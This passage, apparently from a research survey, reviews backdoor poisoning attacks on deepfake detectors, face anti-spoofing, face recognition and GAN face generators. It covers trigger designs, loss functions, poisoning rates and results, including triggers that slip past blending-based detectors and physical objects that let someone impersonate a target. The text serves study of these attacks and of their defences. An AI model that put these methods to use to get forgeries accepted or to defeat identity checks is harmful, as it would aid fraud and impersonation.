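Face X-ray takes $x'$ from another photograph. It compares facial landmarks (points marking the eyes, nose, mouth and outline) and picks one of the 100 closest matches at random. *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images* (Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2022) instead blends two copies of the same photograph, after changing the colour or sharpness of one copy and slightly resizing and shifting the copy that supplies the face. These fakes are very hard to tell from real photographs, so the detector has to learn subtle signs of blending.

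They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake face a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50%. Their detector, trained only on real videos from FaceForensics++ and blends made from them, reached 93.18% on Celeb-DF. It reached only 69.11% on faces that StyleGAN generated whole, which have no blending seam.

### The label conflict

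This way of training interferes with backdoors, as *Poisoned Forgery Face* showed in 2024. Suppose an attacker adds a pattern to some real faces and leaves their labels alone. An ordinary detector sees the pattern only on faces labelled "real" and learns to associate the two. A blending-based detector also uses each marked face to make a fake, and the pattern goes into the fake with it. If $\hat x_k$ is a marked face, $\hat x'_k$ the marked face blended into it, $f$ the detector and $\ell$ the cross-entropy loss, the $N_p$ poisoned faces contribute

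$$L_p = \frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{k=1}^{N_p}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(f(\hat x_k),\text{real}\bigr) + \ell\bigl(f(b(\hat x_k,\hat x'_k)),\text{fake}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term rewards the detector for treating the pattern as a sign of a real face, and the second rewards it for the opposite. A small calculation shows the effect. Imagine that the pattern looks the same in both images and that the detector can see nothing else, so it must give both the same probability $p$ of being real. Its loss on the pair is

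$$-\log p - \log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = 1/2$. The pattern then carries no information about the label, and the detector does best to ignore it and look for the seam.

False labels don't help the attacker much either. These detectors discard images labelled "fake" and train only on those labelled "real", so if the attacker labels a fake "real", it is used to make more fakes.

### A pattern that changes when it moves

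A pattern that looks different after blending avoids the conflict. Outside the mask, the real face and the fake made from it are identical, so any part of the pattern there appears under both labels. *Poisoned Forgery Face* therefore confines the pattern to the region that the facial landmarks outline, which also makes it less visible. Inside the mask, the adjustments $T$ include colour changes, compression and a small shift. The attack focuses on the shift because it is easy to handle mathematically.

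Let $\delta$ be the pattern and $S_{m,n}$ a shift of $m$ pixels vertically and $n$ horizontally. The attacker wants $\delta$ to differ as much as possible from its shifted copies, averaged over all shifts of up to $v$ pixels in each direction. The average of the differences is at least as large as the difference from the average, so

$$\frac{1}{(2v+1)^2}\sum_{m,n}\lVert \delta - S_{m,n}\delta\rVert_1 \;\ge\; \sum_i \bigl|\delta_i - \bar\delta_i\bigr|,$$

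where $\delta_i$ is one pixel of the pattern and $\bar\delta_i$ is the mean over the square of side $2v+1$ around it. The attack trains a small network to produce patterns that make the right-hand side large. Each pixel must then stand out from its neighbours, which gives a fine, busy texture. A white square does badly by this measure, because most of its pixels are the same as those around them. The network can produce the texture at any size, and the attacker adds it at no more than 5% strength, fainter where the face is darker.

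The experiments added triggers to 10% of the real training videos from FaceForensics++ and compared three detectors. Xception is an ordinary classifier that also trains on the dataset's own fakes, while the other two are blending-based. The measure is BD-AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a fake with the trigger as more real than one without it, so a trigger with no effect scores 50%.

| Trigger | Xception (%) | Self-blended images (%) | Face X-ray (%) |
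|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 62.30 | 48.47 | 48.12 |
| Blended picture | 99.73 | 68.13 | 72.10 |
| Pale stripes | 99.64 | 61.18 | 60.33 |
| Hidden pattern fitted to each image | 88.82 | 51.07 | 57.57 |
| Patch with disturbed features | 99.97 | 61.59 | 58.27 |
| Shift-sensitive texture | 99.65 | 84.52 | 79.82 |

Four of the five older triggers work well on Xception, but all five are much weaker on the blending-based detectors, as expected from the label conflict. The new texture regains much of that lost effectiveness and lowers AUC on unmarked faces by at most 1.2 percentage points.

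BD-AUC makes an attack look stronger than an attack success rate does, because it compares fakes with each other and ignores whether any of them would pass as real. The average "fake" score on the self-blended detector is more informative. It fell from about 56 to 16 when the attacker added the texture, so many fakes would probably pass.

The resistance is also less dependable than it appears in the table. When the same detectors were tested on fakes from Celeb-DF, the blended picture scored 87.43% on the self-blended detector and 95.69% on Face X-ray, so label conflict evidently weakens a backdoor without always disabling it. *Poisoned Forgery Face* does not explain these scores.

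The attacker also benefits from knowing the detector, because the size of the square over which the attack compares pixels should match the shifts used in the detector's training. On the self-blended detector, BD-AUC was 84.52% with a square five pixels wide and below 78% with squares three or thirteen pixels wide. The experiments on Face X-ray used a square eleven pixels wide.

### Noise fitted to a detector's weaknesses

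Later attacks used other hidden patterns, all tested on detectors that don't do their own blending. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced one called Bad-Deepfake in *Real is not True*. They searched for a single noise pattern that pushed a trained, unpoisoned detector towards "real" while changing no pixel by more than 2 levels out of 255. To choose which images to poison, they ran ten rounds. In each round they trained a detector from scratch, dropped the 30% of poisoned images that contributed least and drew replacements.

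Sun and colleagues report an ASR of 100%. They tried mixing ratios of 0.5% to 2% with false labels and 5% to 20% with correct labels. With false labels, choosing the images raised the ASR of an ordinary blended trigger by only two to five percentage points.

Like the rough-skin vector, this trigger is partly an adversarial example. The lowest mixing ratio tested was 0.5%, so the results don't show how often the noise would have fooled a detector trained without poison. The attacker also needs a trained detector and, to choose the images, the whole training set.

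### Triggers with a passcode

Anyone who discovers a fixed pattern can use it or search for it, which is a problem for the attacker. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues addressed this with a trigger that depends on both the face and a secret passcode. They had in mind a company that supplies training data and might sell the trigger.

Their generator $G$ takes a face $x$ and a passcode $p$, a string of 100 binary digits, and outputs a faint pattern $\delta = G(x,p)$ to add to that face. A second network, the decoder, tries to read the passcode back from the marked face. Training minimises

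$$L = 2L_{\text{dis}} + 1.5L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{sup}}.$$

The first term penalises visible changes to the face. The second penalises errors in the recovered passcode, so different passcodes have to produce distinguishable patterns. The third applies only to the clean-label attack and rewards patterns that make an already trained detector misjudge the face. This disturbs the face's ordinary features, as clean-label attacks usually do.

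Without decoys, a detector would tend to learn the generator's general traces and respond to any passcode. Yuan and colleagues therefore added decoys, which are faces with patterns from ten other passcodes and labels that contradict the backdoor. They serve the same purpose as the honest fakes in the smile attack.

The experiments tested two labelling scenarios on eight detectors, none of them blending-based. Four were general image classifiers and four were specialised forgery detectors, including one that looks for traces in an image's frequencies and one that looks for the marks generators leave when they enlarge an image.

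In the first scenario, they added a hidden pattern to 10% of the real faces and labelled them "fake". This backdoor makes the detector classify genuine photographs as forged, the opposite of what all the others in this section do. It could help somebody discredit evidence. The attack success rate was between 98.84% and 100% with the right passcode and never exceeded 2.20% with a wrong one, even one that closely resembled it.

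In the clean-label scenario, the attack gets fakes accepted as real. Yuan and colleagues marked 10% of the real faces and kept the label "real". The attack success rate ranged from 90.10% to 97.68%. Wrong passcodes worked slightly more often than in the other scenario, with a success rate of up to 8.53% on one detector. In both scenarios, accuracy on ordinary faces stayed within two percentage points of the unattacked detector's.

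The stated poisoning rate is 5%, because the marked faces are a tenth of one class and the classes are equal in size. That figure excludes the decoys, which made up half of the real faces in the first scenario and half of the fakes in the second. Including them, the attacker altered around 30% of the training images. Decoy sets as small as 20% of a class also worked, but these still required altering about 15% of the images. Altering that many would be easy for a data supplier, but not for somebody who uploads pictures for developers to collect.

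Yuan and colleagues compared triggers under clean labels, averaging the ASR over four detectors. Their trigger reached 97.26%, the blended picture 95.98% and the texture from *Poisoned Forgery Face* 92.05%. The gain over the blended picture is small, so the main advantages of their trigger are that it is harder to see and that nobody can reproduce it without the passcode.

Four common defences failed to remove the backdoor. Three try to repair the trained model with a small set of clean images, and one isolates suspicious training data. In the clean-label scenario, ASR was 96.62% without a defence and between 84.19% and 98.68% with one, depending on the defence. With false labels, ASR never fell below 99%. The same four defences had done little against *Poisoned Forgery Face*, where BD-AUC on the self-blended detector stayed above 81%.

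Yuan and colleagues processed marked images of 512 by 512 pixels before passing them to one of the detectors. Noise, compression and cropping made little difference to the attack success rate (ASR), but it fell quickly with blur, and at a radius of 11 the trigger had almost no effect. They argue that such heavy blurring spoils the picture and is therefore unlikely in practice. However, many websites shrink uploaded images, which also averages neighbouring pixels, and the study didn't test this.

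Blurring may also weaken the shift-sensitive texture, because it replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings, and the attack trains the texture to differ from that average. *Poisoned Forgery Face* tested compression, brightness and contrast but not blur. Compression weakened the attack most, lowering BD-AUC on the self-blended detector from 84.52% to 78.41%.

### Poisoning a check for live faces

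Face anti-spoofing is the related task of telling a live person in front of the camera from a photograph or a screen, usually before face recognition begins. In the 2025 attack described in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, the attacker hides the features of one chosen spoof image in images of live faces, which keep their correct labels.

The experiments used two video datasets, SiW and OULU-NPU, and two detectors, STDN and PatchNet. STDN separates traces of spoofing from the rest of the face, and PatchNet identifies the camera or display from small patches of skin. The error rate in the table is the average of the rate at which a detector rejects live people and the rate at which it accepts the type of spoof it misses most often.

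| Detector and test | Injection rate (%) | Error before (%) | Error after (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDN, SiW, unfamiliar type of spoof | 50 | 12.68 | 19.06 | 100.00 |
| PatchNet, SiW, new poses and expressions | 60 | 2.56 | 1.98 | 100.00 |
| PatchNet, OULU-NPU, new cameras | 80 | 8.37 | 8.00 | 43.33 |

The attacker has to replace far more data than in the other attacks. The paper calls the attack hard to notice, which is truer of PatchNet than of STDN. STDN's error rose by half, although the paper says it hardly changed. STDN was also at an unusual disadvantage in that test because it had trained only on printed photographs, whereas the chosen spoof was a face on a screen. On the easier SiW test that PatchNet failed, the attack couldn't raise STDN's ASR without also raising its error rate.

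ASR here is measured on one particular spoof image, so 100% means that the system reliably accepted that image. It is weak evidence of how the system would treat other pictures of the same person.

### What blending would do to a smile

The label conflict should affect natural triggers at least as much as added ones. When a detector blends a smiling photograph with a slightly shifted copy of itself, the face in the result is still smiling. Every smile in the training data therefore appears once under "real" and once under "fake", so smiling should predict neither label. A shift of a few pixels can change a fine texture completely but barely alters a smile, so an attacker can't use the method of *Poisoned Forgery Face* to avoid the conflict. Youth, make-up and glasses would also survive blending.

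The smile attack would also lose its correctly labelled fakes if the detector trained only on images labelled "real". The detector would discard the unsmiling fakes, treat the smiling ones as photographs, and blend them. It would then train on two smiling faces, one of which has a seam, instead of a smiling and an unsmiling face with different labels.

Han and colleagues did not test this inference, and it could be wrong or only partly right in at least two ways.

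Face X-ray makes blended fakes by replacing a face with one from a different photograph that has similar landmarks. This usually matches the mouths as well, so a smiling face tends to receive another smile. But the smile attack relies on unusually broad smiles, and the 100 closest matches to a very broad smile may nearly all be narrower. Very broad smiles would then be somewhat rarer among the blended fakes than among the real faces, and the detector could still learn a weak association between very broad smiles and "real".

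The other concerns detectors that train on both blends and ready-made fakes. This combination is realistic, since adding ready-made fakes raised Face X-ray's AUC on one difficult dataset from 71.15% to 80.92% in figures that Shiohara and Yamasaki collected. Such a detector would keep the attacker's correctly labelled fakes in its training data. It could fit all its data with the rule that a face is fake if it has a seam, or if it has a generator's traces and no broad smile. A broadly smiling face generated whole has no seam, so it would pass as real.

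A researcher could test the inference by editing broad smiles into 10% of the real videos in FaceForensics++, keeping the labels, and training a self-blended detector on the result. The test images should be face swaps with and without the same edited smile. StyleGAN faces would be a poor choice because a clean version of this detector already does badly on them, so a high ASR would mean little. If the inference is right, BD-AUC should be close to 50% and no higher than a clean detector's on the same images.

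Two comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. The first is to train an ordinary classifier on the same poisoned videos and the dataset's own fakes. It should learn the backdoor, which would show that the poison can work. The second is to train a version of Face X-ray that blends unsmiling faces into the smiling photographs, which would remove the smile from the fakes. If the label conflict blocked the backdoor before, this version should learn the backdoor.

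### Added and natural triggers compared

Both kinds of trigger succeed nearly every time on ordinary classifiers, so they differ in other ways. Han and colleagues measured two of these differences on the same detector, at the same poisoning rate. They rotated the test images ten degrees and asked 22 people which images looked poisoned.

| Trigger | ASR (%) | ASR after rotation (%) | Images people flagged (%) |
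|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 99.80 | 11.00 | 61.36 |
| Hidden pattern fitted to each image | 100.00 | – | 88.64 |
| Slight warp | 98.40 | 62.70 | 6.82 |
| Rough skin | 97.10 | 98.40 | 11.36 |
| Broad smile | 97.70 | 98.50 | 13.64 |
| Broad smile and young age | 99.30 | 98.70 | 9.09 |

Rotating an image pushes most of the square trigger out of the frame and disturbs the warp trigger, but a smile is still present. This robustness to rotation is the clearest advantage of natural triggers in the published results.

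The evidence on visibility is weaker because each percentage probably comes from only 44 judgements. Participants flagged 2.27% of the clean images, or one in 44, and all the other percentages are also multiples of 1/44. The warp and the smile would then differ by only three images. The natural triggers were clearly less conspicuous than the square, but no less conspicuous than the warp.

The hidden pattern did worst in this table, although its designers meant it to be invisible. In the study for *Poisoned Forgery Face*, 74 participants flagged the same type of trigger in 50.45% of images and the shift-sensitive texture in 37.38%. All of those images were fakes, and the paper gives no figure for the same fakes without a trigger, so some participants may have noticed the forgery rather than the trigger. Yuan and colleagues used a standard measure of pixel differences instead of a study with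 people. By that measure, their clean-label trigger changes the image slightly more than the hidden pattern does. They acknowledge that such measures are a poor guide to what people notice, so nobody yet knows how invisible their trigger is.

The two kinds of trigger also require different access. The smile attack requires false labels, but no detector or existing training images. Clean-label patterns work without false labels, but the attacker must alter real faces already in the dataset. *Poisoned Forgery Face* altered a tenth of the real videos, and Yuan and colleagues altered many more images, counting the decoys.

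An added pattern is a more flexible trigger than a natural one such as a smile, because a forger can put it on any finished fake, including a face swap in which the expression matters. A smile has to suit the picture, and it would make a forged video of a politician announcing a disaster less convincing.

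## Face recognition: expressions, make-up and worn objects as triggers

Researchers tried natural triggers on face recognition models, which identify people, before trying them on forgery detectors. Most of the evidence from real photographs comes from work on face recognition.

### Naming a person instead of judging a picture

The recognition models in most of these experiments are classifiers with one output per person. The attacker usually wants to be identified as a specific person, such as a manager who may enter a locked room. The trigger works for anyone in an all-to-one attack, but for only one person in a one-to-one attack, where the model should still correctly identify everyone else who uses it.

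The target class in face recognition is much smaller than in forgery detection, because one person may have only a few dozen photographs, while the "real" class covers thousands of people. False labels are also easier to spot. Anyone who knows two colleagues will notice a picture of one under the other's name, but few people would notice that a good fake is wrongly labelled "real".

### Expressions and face filters

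Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020), in *FaceHack*, ran two experiments with changes to the face as triggers. One used FaceApp, a phone app with filters that make a face look older, younger, made-up or smiling. The researchers took a few hundred photographs of each of ten celebrities and trained a small network from scratch. The attack was one-to-one, meaning that a filter applied to one celebrity's picture was meant to make the network identify it as another celebrity. Each filter changed 78% to 88% of the image.

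The other experiment used real expressions. CelebA's annotations record whether a person is smiling, raising their eyebrows, narrowing their eyes or opening their mouth slightly, so the researchers could select photographs by expression without editing them. They labelled these photographs with the target's name and retrained part of an existing network. This attack was all-to-one. The poisoning rates were 10% and 15% for the filters, and 33% and 50% for the expressions.

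| Trigger | ASR at lower poisoning rate (%) | ASR at higher poisoning rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old-age filter | 70.0 | 85.0 |
| Young-age filter | 66.7 | 94.7 |
| Make-up filter | 58.3 | 68.4 |
| Smile filter | 81.8 | 89.5 |
| Real smile | 70 | 90 |
| Raised eyebrows | 40 | 70 |
| Narrowed eyes | 70 | 60 |
| Slightly open mouth | 30 | 80 |

The result for the real smile would be the best evidence that a network can learn an unedited expression as a trigger, but the success rate for each expression comes from only ten test photographs. Nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 56% to almost 100%, and the apparent drop for narrowed eyes is a difference of one photograph.

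The design also hides accidental activation. Sarkar and colleagues used expressionless faces as the correctly labelled training data, so the network saw smiles only under the target's name. It would probably give that name to an innocent person who smiled at the camera. The smile backdoor's benign accuracy of 94% does not measure this error if the ordinary test images were expressionless too, as seems likely.

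Defences had somewhat mixed results against these models, although Sarkar and colleagues, who ran six and examined a seventh on paper, concluded that their triggers got past all of them. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small change that sends every input to one class, identified the right target in only one of eight models. STRIP, which blends each input with other images and checks whether the model's output changes, detected none of the filtered faces and at most 30% of the expressions. But grouping images by the network's internal activity detected 68% of the smile-filter images and 60% of the open mouths. Retraining with noisy images cut the ASR for narrowed eyes from at least 60% to 20%, while accuracy stayed above 90%. The researchers counted this as a failure because the method is supposed to bring the ASR below 10%, but there were only ten test images, so 20% represents two faces.

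### Seven objects that people wore

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) provide much firmer evidence in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They used the 3,205 pictures to retrain the last layers of three existing recognition networks. For each object, they repeated the all-to-one attack with each volunteer in turn as the target.

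At a poisoning rate of 25%, six of the objects had an ASR of at least 98% on VGG16, one of the three networks, and accuracy on ordinary photographs was at least 98%. The earrings had an ASR of only 69%. Results on the other two networks were similar, although the ASR for white tape fell to 81% on one of them. Blurring, compressing or adding noise to the test photographs barely weakened the sunglasses and bandana backdoors, even when it noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs.

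The tattoos worked as triggers even though they are small, so size alone does not explain why the earrings failed. Wenger and colleagues suspected that position was the cause and tested this by editing the photographs. They moved the earrings to the middle of the face and the sunglasses and bandana down to the neck, then retrained VGG16 each time.

| Object | ASR on the face (%) | BA on the face (%) | ASR off the face (%) | BA off the face (%) |
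|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 99 | 100 | 69 | 91 |
| Bandana | 98 | 100 | 72 | 93 |
| Sunglasses | 99 | 100 | 81 | 90 |

A recognition network relies mostly on the middle of the face, where differences between people are most useful for telling them apart, so it can't easily learn an object worn near the edges. Instead, it learns features of the volunteers' faces that the poisoned photographs also have in common. It then identifies some of those volunteers as the target even when they aren't wearing the object, which is why accuracy falls along with the ASR. On DenseNet, another of the networks, sunglasses at the neck had an ASR of 100%, but accuracy was only 82%. The same fault partly explains the high ASR, since a model that identifies too many people as the target will also do so when they wear the trigger.

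The attacker doesn't need to control the whole dataset. Wenger and colleagues added photographs of their volunteers to photographs of 65 public figures, chose one public figure as the target and put triggers on a quarter of the volunteers' pictures. Sunglasses still worked every time and the bandana 98% of the time, though the success rate for white tape dropped to 68%.

They also trained models on photographs with a digital cut-out of the sunglasses or bandana pasted on, and tested them on people wearing the real object. The real objects worked about as well as the pasted ones. This partly resolves the doubt about edited triggers, because these networks evidently learned the object and not just the traces of editing. The doubt remains for smiles, because a generator draws a new mouth for every face, whereas a cut-out is a photograph of the same pair of sunglasses.

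### Make-up from a transfer network

Make-up covers the part of the face that matters most to these models, and wearing it does not look suspicious. *MakeupAttack* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2024) adds it with a make-up transfer network $G$, which takes a face $s$ and a reference photograph $r$ and returns $s$ wearing the make-up from $r$. The attacker applies $G$ to 10% of the training photographs and relabels them with the target's name.

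The attack then goes back and forth between the two networks. After the recognition model has trained for a while, the attacker uses it to improve the make-up. If $M(x)$ stands for the features that the model extracts from an image $x$, and $x_{\text{target}}$ is an ordinary photograph of the target, the added term in the training of $G$ is

$$1-\cos\bigl(M(x_{\text{target}}),\,M(G(s,r))\bigr).$$

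It is small when the made-up face and the target have similar features. The attacker regenerates the poisoned photographs with the improved network and swaps them into the training set, and the recognition model continues training.

Sun and colleagues call this a black-box attack that needs only queries and data poisoning, but it seems to need more access than that. Queries normally return a name or a score, whereas this term uses the model's internal features. In the published procedure, the attacker also retrieves the partly trained model and replaces training data while training continues. A platform that trains models for customers could do this, but someone who only contributes photographs could not.

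Their own results, however, show that the extra access barely raises the ASR. When the attacker poisons the data just once, without the back-and-forth, the average ASR over three networks was 95.4% on a dataset of 62 public figures, compared with 96.0% for the full attack. On a larger dataset of 270 people, it was 99.7% compared with 99.8%. The refinement mainly improved accuracy on the smaller dataset, raising the average from 85.1% to 89.4%, compared with 89.0% for a clean model.

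Other hidden triggers worked poorly on the smaller dataset. A slight warp, which did well in the forgery experiments of Han and colleagues, had an average ASR of only 23.6% on this dataset but worked almost perfectly on the larger one. Sun and colleagues attribute the poor results to the shortage of training images and to how much pictures of one person vary in pose, light and expression.

The make-up was added digitally in both training and testing. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether a person could trigger the backdoor by wearing the make-up in front of a camera, or measure how often ordinary make-up triggers it by accident. Such accidents were probably rare, since public figures presumably wear plenty of make-up in photographs and accuracy didn't suffer. But they would also be rare if the model had learned the transfer network's traces instead of the make-up.

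### Surroundings and colour

The trigger can also be the place where someone is standing. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Scenedoor*, reconstruct a scene in three dimensions from several photographs and blend training faces into it. A model trained on these images identifies anyone who appears in that scene as the person the attacker chose. They report that the attack beat five earlier ones in effectiveness, stealth and robustness. This seems to conflict with the finding that triggers away from the face do badly, though a background is far larger than an earring. The attack would also depend on how tightly the system crops the picture, since a close crop removes most of the scene.

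The colour of a worn object matters even when the object stays the same. *Color Matters* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) tested masks and sunglasses, each in black and in white, in federated learning with two malicious participants out of ten. An image-editing model added the accessories to CelebA photographs. The task was to classify hair colour, not to identify people.

| Object | Attack | ASR, black version (%) | ASR, white version (%) |
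|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Black hair classified as blond | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Mask | Blond hair classified as black | 99.9 | 91.3 |
| Sunglasses | Black hair classified as blond | 87.9 | 94.1 |
| Sunglasses | Blond hair classified as black | 96.6 | 93.0 |

In every row, the colour closer to the target class worked better. The pattern held when the attackers used a stronger method and the server filtered out suspicious updates. Herath and colleagues conclude that a defence tested against one colour may look more effective than it is.

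It is unclear how much of this would apply to identifying people. A hair-colour classifier can be expected to respond to pale or dark areas near the head, so a white mask may make it slightly more likely to predict blond hair even without poisoning. Herath and colleagues give no ASR for a clean model, which would have shown how large that effect is.

### When the model has never seen the person

A classifier with one output per employee would need retraining whenever somebody joined. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe what modern systems do instead. One network finds the face, another checks that it belongs to a live person, and a third turns it into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. The system stores the embedding $e_1$ when someone enrols and later compares it with a new one, $e_2$. The two match if

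$$d(e_1,e_2)\le\delta,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between them and $\delta$ is a fixed threshold. The people who use such an open-set system needn't appear in the training data, so the attacker can't simply attach a trigger to a future user's name.

Voth found in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that attacks that worked on ordinary classifiers did poorly on open-set recognition, and Voth (2025) reports the same for digital sunglasses, real sunglasses, a hat and a red square. Voth's remedy is a special loss function, which requires control over training. These poor results weaken the evidence from the experiments with ten volunteers or a few dozen celebrities.

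Le Roux and colleagues attacked face recognition systems using only data poisoning. Their backdoor makes all faces with the trigger produce similar embeddings, so if an accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger, anyone else who wears it matches the accomplice. Across 20 system configurations and 15 attack scenarios, one backdoored network was enough to compromise the whole system. The triggers were mostly patches and stripes, along with glasses and a mask, so nobody has yet shown the same for an expression or make-up. The attack also only lets someone impersonate a willing accomplice, which is weaker than impersonating the manager.

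### Other people wear sunglasses too

To measure accidental activation, Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 other accessories, including scarves, masks, headbands and jewellery, and counted how often each one set off the backdoor. When the trigger was a bandana, more than half of the accessories set off the backdoor over 50% of the time, and headbands and hats were among those that did so most often.

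The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. This was because three volunteers happened to wear eyeglasses in their ordinary photographs, so the model learned that something over the eyes doesn't by itself indicate the target. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained the model, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

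An attacker can supply such examples deliberately. Wenger and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas, which sharply reduced accidental activation but did not eliminate it. The honest fakes in the smile attack and the decoys in the passcode attack use the same technique.

*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test. They took 21,238 photographs of ten volunteers with seven triggers: sunglasses, a face mask, a fake beard, a hat, a headband, a sticker and earrings. They used 8,104 of these photographs only to test for unwanted activation.

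Their attack is clean-label and one-to-one, and the trigger doesn't appear in the poisoned photographs, which all show the target. The attacker instead adds faint noise, which the most successful version chooses by minimising

$$1-\cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{poison}},\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{trigger}}\bigr).$$

Here $L_{\text{poison}}$ is the model's loss on the noisy photographs, $L_{\text{trigger}}$ is its loss on pictures of the attacker wearing the trigger, labelled with the target's name, and each gradient is the direction in which training would change the model's weights $\theta$. If the directions agree, training on the harmless-looking photographs also trains the model to identify the attacker wearing the trigger as the target. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture and the training data.

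When 5% to 10% of the target's photographs contained noise, the sunglasses reached an ASR of 85% to 100% for five pairs of attacker and target. With fainter noise, the ASR depended heavily on the pair. A fake beard reached 98% for one pair and 71% for another, while sunglasses reached 25% and 47%. Earrings again had a low ASR, at 2% and 11%.

Dao and colleagues measured two kinds of accident, in which the attacker wears an object similar to the trigger or someone else wears the trigger itself.

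| Trigger | ASR (%) | Attacker wears a similar object (%) | Other people wear the trigger (%) | Other people, after countermeasure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake beard | 98.7 | 50.8 | 12.5 | 3.9 |
| Sunglasses | 97.5 | 0.7 | 13.9 | 2.5 |

The countermeasure adds a term for each of the other volunteers that rewards the model for naming them correctly when they wear the trigger. It left the ASR unchanged and did almost nothing to stop similar objects from activating the backdoor. Dao and colleagues consider accidental activation a key limitation of their attack. They worry most about other people wearing the trigger, because an employee whom the system greets as the chief executive is likely to report it. They regard activation by similar objects as hard to prevent, since no attacker can anticipate everything that people might wear.

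The 0.7% figure for sunglasses is less reassuring for an attacker than it looks, because Dao and colleagues chose the similar objects by their own judgement, and those for sunglasses included headbands. They warn against ranking triggers by these figures. Their ten volunteers were also all Asian and aged 20 to 25, and nine were men.

In one of their experiments, a clean model had a natural backdoor in Tao and colleagues' sense, with no attacker involved. One volunteer wore black eyeglasses in most of his training photographs, and the model misidentified another volunteer as him in 26% of the pictures in which the second volunteer wore sunglasses. Adding just 12 correctly labelled pictures of the first volunteer in sunglasses raised the figure to 75%. An attacker who can choose the target would do well to pick someone who already wears something like the trigger.

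### Common triggers and rare ones

If $N$ people pass a camera each day, a share $q$ of them happen to wear the trigger, and the backdoor fires for a share $a$ of those, the expected number of accidental activations per day is $Nqa$. Suppose 1,000 people pass and 5% wear sunglasses. An all-to-one backdoor that always fires would misidentify 50 people a day and would be discovered the same morning. A backdoor that fires at Dao and colleagues' rate of 13.9% would misidentify about seven, or about one with their countermeasure.

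A rare object brings $q$ close to zero but makes the poisoned photographs stand out. A person checking the data will wonder why so many show a red hat or green sunglasses, the examples used in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025). Wenger and colleagues advise choosing an object unusual enough to avoid accidental triggering and common enough to escape attention, but this does little to resolve the trade-off.

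Automatic inspection may make common triggers riskier for attackers. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) have five models that process both images and text vote on whether a face carries a trigger such as make-up, and report that they found every poisoned image. Such a system could also flag ordinary people in make-up, so it tries to correct flagged images instead of rejecting them.

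Using the attacker's own face as the trigger largely avoids the trade-off. In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) train a face verification system to declare that two faces match whenever one of them is the attacker's. Nobody else has that face, except perhaps a twin, and it looks no stranger than any other. But this trigger works only for the face's owner and can't be passed on or changed.

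### What should carry over to forgery detectors

The finding that networks can learn real objects in real photographs as triggers should carry over to forgery detectors, because it doesn't depend on the number of classes. Correctly labelled near-misses should also remain valuable, since their value has already appeared in both fields. Triggers that resemble the target class should keep their advantage too, and Han and colleagues' optimised rough skin is an extreme example of such a trigger.

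Poisoning rates are hard to compare across studies because the training sets differ in size. Wenger and colleagues' rate of 25% is far higher than the 2.78% in the smile attack, but their training set held only about 430 ordinary photographs, so 25% meant about 140 poisoned ones. Han and colleagues used roughly ten times as many.

The rule about position may not hold for forgery detectors. Recognition networks rely most on the middle of the face because the features that identify a person are there, whereas traces of forgery can appear in the hair, at the jaw or in the background. Earrings might therefore work better as a trigger for a forgery detector than for a recognition network, provided they aren't cropped out of the image.

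Face recognition and forgery detection differ most in what happens when a backdoor fires by accident. At a door, every accident produces a wrong name, and someone sees it happen. When a smile backdoor in a forgery detector fires by accident, it lets through somebody else's fake, and the forger has no reason to report the error. A common trigger is therefore less of a risk to the attacker here, and the backdoor could stay in use for longer. Nobody has published a count of such accidents for the smile attack, let alone one on the scale of Dao and colleagues' 8,104 photographs.

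## Face generators with planted triggers

Unlike a backdoored forgery detector, which misclassifies images, a backdoored generator produces the wrong image. A generated face has no correct label, so researchers can't measure benign accuracy. They usually report the Fréchet inception distance (FID) instead, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID is better, and a backdoored generator seems normal if its FID on ordinary inputs is close to a clean generator's. Researchers can still measure the attack success rate (ASR).

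Natural triggers are harder to define for face generators than for forgery detectors. A detector receives a picture, which can contain a natural trigger such as a smile, but some generators receive only random numbers. Others receive a picture to edit or a written prompt, and either can include an ordinary feature of a scene. How natural a trigger can be therefore depends mostly on which input contains it.

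### Triggers in a GAN's latent code

Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), in *BAAAN*, proposed the first backdoor attack on GANs. They trained the generator $G$ against two discriminators. The usual one, $D$, compared ordinary training photographs with faces generated from ordinary codes $z$. The other, $D_{\text{bd}}$, compared the pictures that the attacker wanted with faces generated from triggered codes $z_{\text{bd}}$. Training $G$ raised the average of

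$$\tfrac12\log D(G(z)) + \tfrac12\log D_{\text{bd}}(G(z_{\text{bd}})).$$

The attacker triggers the backdoor by changing the last number in the code to −100. The numbers in the code normally follow a standard normal distribution, in which even a value below −6 occurs about once in a billion draws, so accidental activation is practically impossible. However, the attacker has to control the code that goes into the generator.

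For CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the attacker chose only pictures of women. The generator learned to produce women's faces from triggered codes and the usual mixture of faces from ordinary ones. On ordinary codes, its FID was about 2% better than a clean generator's. Salem and colleagues warn that such a generator could supply unfair data on demand.

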